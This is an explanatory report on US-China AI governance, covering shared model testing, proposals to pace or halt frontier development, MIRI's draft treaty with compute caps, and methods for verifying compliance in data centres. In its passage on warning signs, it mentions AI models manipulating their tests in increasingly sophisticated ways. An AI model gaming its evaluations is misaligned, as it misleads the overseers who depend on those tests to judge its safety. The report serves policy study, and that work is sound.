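Many AI safety techniques are more like the later locks than the early ones. For example, developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the chatbots better behaved but also much more useful. A laboratory that shared this method with a rival would improve the rival's product. Simple procedures for isolating a model during a test would be easier to share.

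### Using the dialogue and the institutes

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that the United States and China start by writing common guidelines for automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. It wants Washington to use the AI dialogue agreed in September for this. The two sides would also discuss which verification technologies they might use, and whether officials from each side should audit the other or leave it to a third party. The institute cites as a precedent the Seoul commitments, which both American and Chinese companies signed.

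It also recommends that the international network work with similar institutes in non-member countries, including China's, on guidelines and verification techniques. Other countries matter partly because American and Chinese developers both rent a lot of computing power abroad. It calls for Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. None of this would require China to join the network, or either country to give the other access to its models. The same think tank also wants tighter controls on chips for China.

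Guidelines on automated research are more ambitious in subject than in form, because leading companies guard this work most closely. A guideline with a real threshold would need figures on how much of the research a company's models do and how much they speed it up. Rivals could use those figures to judge how quickly the company is moving. The first guidelines would therefore probably describe good practice without including numbers.

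The trade officials who run the dialogue would need to include CAISI and Chinese testers who are allowed to discuss their methods. A manageable first task would be for both sides to test one published model, such as GLM-5.3, in English and Mandarin, and then work out together why their scores differ.

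## Limits on training and on the pace of development

Two countries that tested a model together would each remain free to build a more dangerous one unless their governments also limited development. Proposals for such limits range from slowing development only when warning signs appear to banning nearly all large training runs, perhaps for decades.

### Agreed warning signs

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, advises the two countries to negotiate when to slow or pause AI development, not how fast it may advance. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that they choose early indicators of danger in advance. Her examples include a rapid increase in the AI research that AI does by itself, models manipulating their tests in more sophisticated ways, and unusual jumps in compute. If the indicators showed a dangerous capability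 approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified steps before reaching it.

The United States and China would both have to join any agreement to limit training or slow development. Each would give up the restricted steps only while there was a warning that safeguards had fallen behind, and they would need some way to decide that safeguards had caught up. They would not need to agree about censorship, surveillance or military AI.

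Setting numerical thresholds for the indicators is the hard part. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for AI companies, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Agreement was this broad partly because each expert could interpret "sufficiently" differently. Wagman's first indicator may already be visible. In August, Anthropic's model Claude could lead about 26% of the company's research and development work under human supervision, up from almost none in February, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* ("Claude now 'leads' 26% of research and development work"). Negotiators would have to set the threshold above today's level or accept a pause as soon as they signed.

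### Preparing to slow down

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without fully halting it, so that safety work can keep up. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI research. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

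The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to a count quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its laboratory DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, while Elon Musk's xAI was absent.

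The statement contains no measure of pace and no commitment to slow down, so companies could sign it without changing what they do. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, accused the signatories of "softpedaling" a danger that many experts think could destroy civilisation. thezvi would also have preferred a stronger statement, but thinks the vagueness was deliberate and justified by the number of people who signed. Dean Ball of OpenAI argued that a pacing mechanism could start with just the United States and China.

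Before the presidents met in September, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to put pacing on the agenda. The governments announced an incident channel and further talks instead.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* stated that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mostly change which company was in the lead. A joint pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides.

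This condition is easy to accept while nobody can meet it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down". The company has since done a little more than its condition required.

### A waiting period between models

In September, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes one option, a system of checkpoints in which a model that reached a defined capability could advance only with evidence that it was safe.

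By the end of November, Amodei had proposed a more specific rule, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. It is one of five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Congress would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. People would use the time to study the new model. The law would apply to American companies, and Amodei leaves China to separate diplomacy.

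A small calculation shows what the wait would do. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build a model, and each new model halves the time needed for the next. Five models in a row would take 120 + 60 + 30 + 15 + 7.5 days, or about 233. A wait of $w$ days after each of the first four makes the total

$$232.5 + 4w$$

which is about 473 days for a 60-day wait and 593 for a 90-day one. The real delay would be shorter, since older models could keep working in the meantime. But the wait matters more as the loop speeds up. Building time could shrink almost to nothing, and a 60-day wait would still allow only about six generations a year.

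The rule limits the number of steps but not their size, so companies would try to gain more from each one. Legislators would also have to define what counts as a new model, because a company that improved the same model slightly every week might claim that none of the versions was new.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which exempts safety work and would add only 56 days in the example. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the meantime. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, by contrast, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

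Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first reason would no longer apply if China stopped too. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Anthropic's June statement covers only a temporary pause.

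### The draft treaty

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published the most detailed proposal for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It includes a full draft treaty, whose central article limits the compute used for training.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ operations | Free |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors both approve in writing |
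| More than $10^{24}$ | Banned |
| More than $10^{23}$ of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban covers training a model with more than a hundredth of the compute at which California's law applies. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the ban's limit. Companies could keep running models they had already trained, and the treaty's technical body could exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

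A second group of articles covers chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At roughly $10^{15}$ useful operations per second each, they would need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about two years, to reach the banned level. A hidden cluster below the limit would therefore be too slow to be worth much.

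Countries would have 120 days to find and register all larger clusters. Under the timetable in an appendix, authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but finding smaller clusters could take two years. The treaty's technical body would also track every new AI chip from the factory, and the parties could cap annual production.

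A third group restricts research. Scher and colleagues would forbid or closely supervise work on more efficient training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. They regard this as regrettable but necessary, because better algorithms would otherwise undo the limit on compute. They estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep in touch with many of them.

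The United States and China would form the Executive Council, which could add members later. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. This would give Beijing the equal say that Chinese officials have wanted. But the council would also have to approve any surprise inspection of a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection of itself, which is an odd weakness in a treaty designed for governments that distrust each other.

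Scher and colleagues sketch six stages, since they don't expect anyone to sign the full treaty at once. The first is a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second, the two countries would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs beforehand. Limits on training come only in the third stage, after both sides have had some practice. The full treaty follows in the fourth, and the last two are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence safely.

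Other countries matter because a halt by the United States and China alone would not last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did. Members of the agreement would therefore generally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. If a government still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

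A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards. These terms might work against a small country, but they are much less believable against the United States or China, since an attack on either could start a nuclear war.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. China would give up its chance to overtake, and its companies would be left with whatever gap existed when the limits began. The treaty has no end date, but its drafters suggest lifting the limits once researchers have a record of several years of making AI reliably do what people intend, along with strong protection against misuse. In October 2025, more than 50,000 people signed a similar call to ban superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety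 and strong public support, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

### What a limit would measure

Compute is a convenient thing to limit because developers can calculate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. But such limits age as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After $t$ years, a fixed cap of $10^{24}$ operations would then allow a model as capable as one that takes

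$$10^{24} \times 3^{t}$$

operations today. After four years that is $8 \times 10^{25}$, close to California's line. Sixteen chips that now need two years to reach a given capability would need nine days.

To hold capability constant, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap, which would reach $10^{22}$, the level the treaty leaves free, in a little over four years. If AI doubled the rate of progress, so that the compute needed fell to a ninth each year, the cap would reach that level in about two years. Such a doubling is plausible. The evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

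The research ban is supposed to keep the compute cap effective, so the two limits depend on each other. If some banned research continued, the cap would gradually become less effective even if every laboratory complied with it.

One of the treaty's assumptions is also out of date. When Scher and colleagues wrote it, they thought existing models were probably too weak to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on training and let companies keep running the models they had. They warned that once AI could automate a substantial share of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well. Claude's 26% suggests that this point is close, if it hasn't already passed. A treaty signed now would probably need rules about what existing models may work on, and compliance with those rules is harder to check than the size of a training run.

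Pace is even harder to measure, because it has no agreed unit. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously. But METR had trouble measuring one of the company's models this spring because METR's tests contained too few long tasks. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company thinks this figure almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. Researchers there estimated in March that AI had raised their own output about fourfold, while METR found an increase of nearly twofold.

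Those figures measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict, but an agreement to halve the pace would mean something different under each. Companies also produce most of the data themselves. Anthropic used a version of Claude to rate how much of its research Claude had led, although people checked the results. A waiting period avoids much of the difficulty of measuring pace because both sides can count the days.

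### Objections to limits

One objection is that limits delay the benefits of AI, including new medicines. Some proposals would delay much more than others. A waiting period applies to research on future models, so a company could presumably sell the new model to hospitals in the meantime. The treaty would allow specialised medical systems but not more capable general ones. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction would outweigh the loss. That conclusion is hard to reject if the 10% is right, but the figure is a rough summary of experts' guesses, and someone who thinks the true risk is one in a million has no reason to accept the treaty.

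Others suspect that leading companies want limits to keep out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei's rules would let established laboratories "write the rules" and shut out newcomers. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complained that Amodei had not said who would oversee the regulator. Wagman thinks it is fair to ask whether calls for a slowdown serve competitive interests, but finds the suspicion harder to defend since the recent incidents.

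A waiting period would mainly affect companies at the frontier, so it doesn't obviously help them against smaller ones. Amodei also opposes using new legislation to weaken companies' liability for harm or to stop states from passing stricter safety laws, as thezvi notes with approval. The treaty is more open to the objection that it favors established companies. By mid-2025, companies had already trained 50 to 100 models above its limit, and they could keep running those models while newcomers could not train comparable ones.

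The last worry is that a ban might stay in force after it is no longer needed. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody knows how long the safety problems will take to solve, and that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short. Their treaty provides for a review conference every three years. However, changing it requires consensus in the council, so either Washington or Beijing could keep the ban in force after the other had concluded it was unnecessary. The drafters want the ban to be hard to loosen because they fear short-term pressure more than excessive caution. A government that fears being locked in would prefer limits that expire unless both sides renew them, but then either side could end the halt by declining to renew them.

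Long-lasting controls on chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

### Positions in Washington and Beijing

Trump has shown little interest in slowing down. In July he told reporters that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period", according to GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). Reporter.gr notes that he also criticised Amodei's September proposal, although rival companies quickly supported it. In October Bessent said that worried executives "should slow down", leaving the decision to the companies.

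Some American specialists would accept limits if they were unequal. According to Brookings, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has suggested agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Beijing has no obvious reason to sign such agreements.

China has not publicly endorsed a slowdown either. Guo Jiakun responded to tech leaders' warnings by looking to the United Nations, and even the *Qiushi* essay did not propose a limit on training. A column in Jewish World Review argues that Chinese officials already take the risks seriously and that the difficulty is persuading them that AI safety is not "another name for holding China back".

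Representative Josh Gottheimer backed the employees' statement in August (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and pause advanced development. It has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress. That is closer to what Amodei wants, but neither measure would bind a Chinese laboratory.

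## Checking compliance

Before Washington or Beijing accepted a limit on training, it would want some way to tell whether the other was keeping it. Baker and colleagues break that job into four questions about a country's AI data centres:

- Are they really doing the work that their owners have declared?
- Does that work follow the rules?
- Are they doing anything else as well?
- Does the country have other data centres that it hasn't declared?

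A government that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, and it will choose the weakest. Perfect meters in every known data centre would do little to prevent cheating if nobody looked for unknown ones.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking, which they call layers. The first uses security features inside the AI chips. Two more use devices outside the chips, one to copy the data passing between them and the other to measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. In principle, any one layer would be enough to answer all four questions, but only for large-scale work, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

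### What counting can find

Some arithmetic shows why size matters so much. In a long training run, an Nvidia H100 does about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum. A run of $10^{26}$ operations, the line in California's law, therefore takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 86{,}400} \approx 2.9\ \text{million chip-days}$$

or about 32,000 chips for 90 days. A run of $10^{24}$, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, takes about 320 chips for the same time.

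Each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server. The larger run would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as 37,000 American homes, and its chips would cost nearly $1 billion at $30,000 each. The smaller run would draw about 450 kilowatts, no more than many factories use. So inspectors can look for large runs by counting chips and measuring power use, but they need other evidence to find small ones.

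AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors could record each new chip at these plants and follow it to a data centre. The millions of chips already in use are harder to count, because nobody has kept a central register of them.

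Scher and Thiergart would first have owners report where their chips are. Inspectors would then visit, count a random sample, and leave cameras to show whether any chips moved. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin these visits immediately if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares the IAEA's nuclear inspection tools one by one with possible AI equivalents. Visits to a data centre would reveal its location, size and layout and confirm that its chips were still there, but they wouldn't reveal its models or what the chips were computing.

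Even a very accurate count of AI chips can miss many of them. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published a plan in July for joint American and Chinese regulation that would track 98.5% of AI chips, as *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) reports. If the world had four million chips like the H100, the missing 1.5% would be 60,000. A government with all of them could complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations in 48 days. The missing chips would probably belong to many owners, but a state that tried to collect them might get a large share.

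Ordinary computers are much less worrying. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run spread across separate sites has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that a frontier run on consumer devices would need 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. A more realistic danger is that several clusters of a few thousand AI chips each could work together. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

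### Security features inside the chip

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. The most direct evidence would come from the chips themselves. A feature called secure boot lets a chip run only approved basic software. That software could keep a signed record of each job, showing which code and data produced each model, or which model produced each answer. Inspectors would get this record while the models and data stayed encrypted.

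Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of the necessary features. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips, or the next generation, would withstand attacks by a determined state. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of this technology. To trust the chips, the two governments might have to see detailed designs, which would expose the chipmakers' secrets instead of the laboratories'.

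Engineers usually can't repair flaws in hardware after it is made. Replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues therefore treat this layer as a longer-term option that governments could add after starting with simpler methods.

A more modest use is to have the chip prove roughly where it is. The chip answers a signal from a server whose location the verifier knows, and the verifier times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond and no signal travels faster, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most about 300 kilometres from the server. The method works only if nobody can copy the secret key that identifies the chip, and Scher and Thiergart think a version secure enough for rival states is at least two years away.

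Chips could also be designed to stop working without a regularly renewed licence, which would make hidden data centres useless. But whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's computers, and neither government is likely to give its rival that power. Baker and colleagues suggest letting each country license its own chips while the other monitors the licences issued. This would give up automatic enforcement but keep most of the information that licensing provides.

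### Devices beside the chip

Outside devices avoid some of these difficulties, because engineers can design them for security alone and add them to chips already in use. One such device, a network tap, copies data as it passes between machines. A verifier could compare the copy with the owner's declaration to learn whether a data centre was training a model or only running one, and sometimes which model. The data could include customers' messages and a company's most valuable research. Sending it to a foreign government would be unacceptable, so designers want the raw data to stay inside the building.

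Network taps are an established technology outside AI. Germany's main stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. For the strongest checks on AI, taps would have to capture everything that passes between individual chips, and manufacturers would need to redesign some of the fastest equipment in a data centre to make this possible. Taps on the connections between groups of servers are easier to install but capture less.

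The other kind of device measures power, heat or electromagnetic signals. These readings reveal little about a model, but they show roughly how much work the chips did, which the verifier can compare with the work declared. Researchers call this compute accounting. If a data centre runs 50,000 chips for 90 days, it uses 4.5 million chip-days. If declared and checked work explains 95% of that, 225,000 chip-days remain unexplained. That is less than a tenth of what a run of $10^{26}$ operations needs, so the verifier can rule out a run of that size at the data centre, but it is enough for seven runs of $10^{24}$ operations.

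The verifier also needs to know that the declared work is genuine. It could repeat randomly chosen pieces on computers it trusts and compare the results. As with the IAEA's containers, a sample is enough. If one piece in a thousand is false, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece, even if there are many millions of pieces. Someone has to build a secure place for these checks, because repeating the work requires the model and its data.

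Power readings alone are a less certain check. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, report early evidence that software can easily recognise the type of work from them when nobody is disguising it. The open question that matters for a treaty is whether this works when an operator is trying to disguise the work.

A simpler approach would limit how quickly groups of chips can exchange data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. If such a group produces 100,000 tokens of text a second, at about four bytes each, it needs an outgoing connection of only 0.4 megabytes per second. To train a model of 100 billion parameters together with other groups by the usual method, it would have to exchange about 200 gigabytes at each step. At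 0.4 megabytes per second, one exchange would take almost six days, and training takes many thousands of steps. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not the code the chips run. The gap between the connection speeds needed for producing text and for training will shrink as researchers find ways to train with less communication, so the limit would need regular review.

The time and cost of outside devices depend on the design. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case would take two to three years, with one to two years for development and another to mass-produce and fit it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, MIRI's Cankaya proposes using existing parts and having guards and cameras prevent tampering, so that installation takes weeks or months. Cankaya thinks governments and companies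 would accept a system that cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For the 32,000 chips in the example, those limits are $96 million and $10 million. Nobody has yet built a complete system that meets these targets.

### Staff, inspectors and spies

Methods that rely on people need much less preparation. In a formal whistleblower programme, employees would see part of what their company had declared and regularly meet the verifiers in person, so that they could safely report anything false. Verifiers could reward whistleblowers or keep their names secret. One informed employee could answer any of the four questions, including whether the company has a hidden data centre. Because employees might also give away trade secrets, Baker and colleagues would restrict them to a narrow set of agreed questions.

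Large projects are hard to keep quiet. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google 1,254 to its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is

$$1-0.99^{287} \approx 94\%$$

If only ten people knew about a secret project, the estimated chance of a leak would be 10%. The real chance depends on who they are, and it could be lower if a government chose loyal staff and watched them closely. Automation also makes leaks less likely, because a secret project needs fewer people as AI does more of the research.

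Interviews work even on staff who would not volunteer information, because people who are lying as a group may contradict one another. They expose about as much as a whistleblower programme and are equally ready to use. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, using informants, intercepted messages, satellites and hacking. Fist and colleagues want American agencies to find out where other countries keep large numbers of AI chips and what they use them for. They expect these agencies to do much of the checking if governments make a deal before the devices are ready. This evidence is hard to use openly, because a government may lose its source if it explains how it knows about a secret data centre, but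 may not be believed otherwise.

The most intrusive method is to put foreign inspectors inside the laboratories, as AI Frontiers proposes. They would have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, and could use AI systems to search these for signs of a violation. AI companies already do much of the necessary monitoring, since they log their experiments and often record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could enforce rules that cannot be checked by counting chips, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research without human involvement.

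A rival's inspectors would see all of a laboratory's secrets as they appeared, while spies and hackers get only some of them, late, and may get caught. Companies can also improve their security against theft. Both points weaken the AI Frontiers argument that inspections would change little because states can already steal these secrets. The argument is stronger when both governments are frightened enough to slow down anyway, because research secrets lose some of their value when neither side may use them to get ahead.

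### Proving a claim without showing the model

Suppose OpenAI wants to convince Chinese officials that a model has passed an agreed biological test, but can't give them the model. It can still give them a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the model's file. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the hash, but changing even one parameter would produce a different hash, so OpenAI is committed to one exact version.

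OpenAI then loads the model into a sealed computer and the officials load their test. A program that both sides have inspected confirms that the model matches the hash, runs the test, reports "pass" or "fail" and erases everything else. The answer is one bit, while a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. A million answers would contain less than a ten-millionth as much information as the model. Even a small leak could do damage, though, if it contained a password or an encryption key.

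According to Lawfare, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version of this. Human inspectors can't help remembering what they see, but programmers can write code that keeps only the agreed result, according to the article. The parties in that demonstration were cooperating, however. Between hostile governments, the chip inside the sealed computer would bring back the security problems of the first layer.

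Cankaya's design is meant to work without both countries having to trust the same chip. Taps calculate hashes of all the data entering and leaving a group of servers. The verifier receives the hashes, while the owner keeps the data. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data in a sealed room inside its own data centre. If it can't, it fails the check. Three sets of computers in the room, one trusted by each country and one by a third party, then repeat the servers' work separately. A short verdict leaves the room only if all three results match.

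The taps could be used for spying, so the owner needs to know exactly what they send. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, proposes splitting the outgoing optical fibre so that the owner receives an identical copy and can recalculate every hash. The splitter is little more than two strands of glass fused together, and both sides can examine it under a microscope.

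Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually replace the sealed room. The owner could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer while revealing nothing else. Fist and colleagues find that this is still far too slow for frontier models. Prize competitions worth more than $4 million have made such proofs faster, by an average of 2 to 11 times in most categories and up to 150 times in one.

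These methods can prove that the biological test was run on the model, but not that the test would have detected a dangerous model.

### What engineers have built

Companies began building and testing several of these ideas in 2026. The British engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system that taps the network connecting a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of their work to check it, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The firm has also begun testing ways to prove that a computer's memory has been wiped. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes, which is the kind of evidence treaty negotiators would need.

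These projects cover a few racks, while a frontier data centre has thousands. Other parts of the plan exist only as designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes the taps that would hash everything crossing a data centre's boundary. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic, but it runs on a reprogrammable switch, and nobody has made the simpler, fixed version that two rivals would probably want. Nobody has built a full data centre that both governments could trust, either.

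Fist and colleagues find that most promising methods still lack a working prototype, partly because hardware is expensive. A single rack can cost more than $3 million and a good test cluster tens of millions. They want the US government and industry to form a consortium that would share hardware, offer prizes and eventually build a fully verifiable data centre. In one proposed contest, teams would sign mock agreements, then win money for breaking them undetected or for catching another team doing so. Such contests would find many weaknesses cheaply, though probably not all those a large intelligence service would find.

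### Which agreements each method could serve

| Method | Bans on uses | Shared tests | Limits on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and site visits | Little help | Little help | Show where large runs are possible |
| Features inside chips | Could record which model did a job | Could identify the model under test | Could record the size of a run |
| Network taps | Could sample a model's work | Could link the tested model to the one in service | Could tell training from ordinary use |
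| Power and other sensors | Little help | Little help | Could reveal large unexplained work |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Could expose secret programmes | Could expose careless or dishonest testing | Could expose runs too small to count |
| Intelligence agencies | Could expose secret programmes | Could expose a hidden model | Could find undeclared data centres |

Limits on large training runs fit these methods best. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that, even on pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes needs only simple monitoring hardware and one data centre that both sides have checked. MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ operations would be much harder to enforce than a limit near California's threshold, because a few hundred chips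 are enough to exceed it.

Bans on uses are the hardest to check. According to the Oxford report, AI would be far harder to check in weapons and mobile devices than in data centres. A drone's computer is small, and no army would let a rival tap it. On nuclear weapons, Sun Chenghao's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* lists verification and the lack of strategic trust among the obstacles to deeper cooperation on AI. Almost all evidence about nuclear uses would have to come from whistleblowers and spies. Taps could be more useful for checking a ban on AI helping with biological weapons, at least when the model runs in a large monitored data centre. They couldn't monitor an open-weight model running on a user's own machine.

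Amodei's proposed waiting period falls in between. It is easy to check that 60 days have passed, but a verifier would also have to know that researchers weren't using the new model to build the next one. A few researchers asking it for advice would use so little compute that power meters almost certainly wouldn't detect it. Network records might reveal it inside a monitored company, but much of the evidence would have to come from staff.

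### Whether partial checks are enough

Sceptics think the technology is too immature to support a deal, and considerable evidence supports them. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers have made substantial progress. Cankaya notes that nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic instruments that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Fist and colleagues estimate, optimistically, that barely 50 people worldwide work on AI verification. They warn that without better tools, governments could verify a narrow slowdown only by drastic means such as shutting down data centres, which would turn it into a general halt.

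The devices may also be less effective by the time they are installed. If developing and installing them takes three years, and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, a model that now takes 32,000 chips for 90 days would then take about 1,200 chips for the same period. The AI Futures Project is more hopeful, expecting the technology to take one or two years to develop and governments to have about ten years before they could no longer track the compute that matters. Both views could be right, because a treaty might control the newest and largest models for years while older capabilities came to need too little compute to track.

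The usual reply to the sceptics is that no single check has to be perfect. Suppose three independent methods each have a 40% chance of catching a violation. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.6^3 \approx 78\%$$

That is just enough to deter cheating in the earlier example, where winning alone was worth 10. Cankaya adds that a government trying to cheat in secret is easier to stop than an ordinary hacker, because one failed attempt exposes the government, while a hacker can fail a hundred times and try again.

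The calculation assumes that the three methods are independent. If there is also a 30% chance that some arrangement, such as a small and loyal team in an undeclared building, defeats all three at once, the combined figure falls to 55%. It is therefore better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a chip count, a network tap and a whistleblower programme, than to use three versions of the same sensor. The methods can also support one another, since tampering with a tap requires engineers, any of whom might become a whistleblower.

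An agreement also needs a procedure for responding to alarms, many of which will be false. If a system runs 3,000 checks a day and one in 10,000 honest results fails for technical reasons, it will produce about 110 false alarms a year. Treating each one as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but ignoring them would let a cheater pass off real violations as technical faults. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting an explanation, then inspecting more closely, and then temporarily pausing the suspect chips. The two governments would need to agree on these steps before the first alarm.

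Partial checks therefore look good enough for some agreements now. Chip counts, site visits and intelligence could support advance notice of very large training runs, or a cap on them, if neither government believed that a single secret run would be decisive. These checks would not be enough for MIRI's limit or a ban on automated research, both of which need either inspectors inside the laboratories or devices that engineers are still testing. AI Frontiers proposes starting with inspectors and using the time gained to develop the devices. Governments could do this in an emergency, but few would choose to otherwise.

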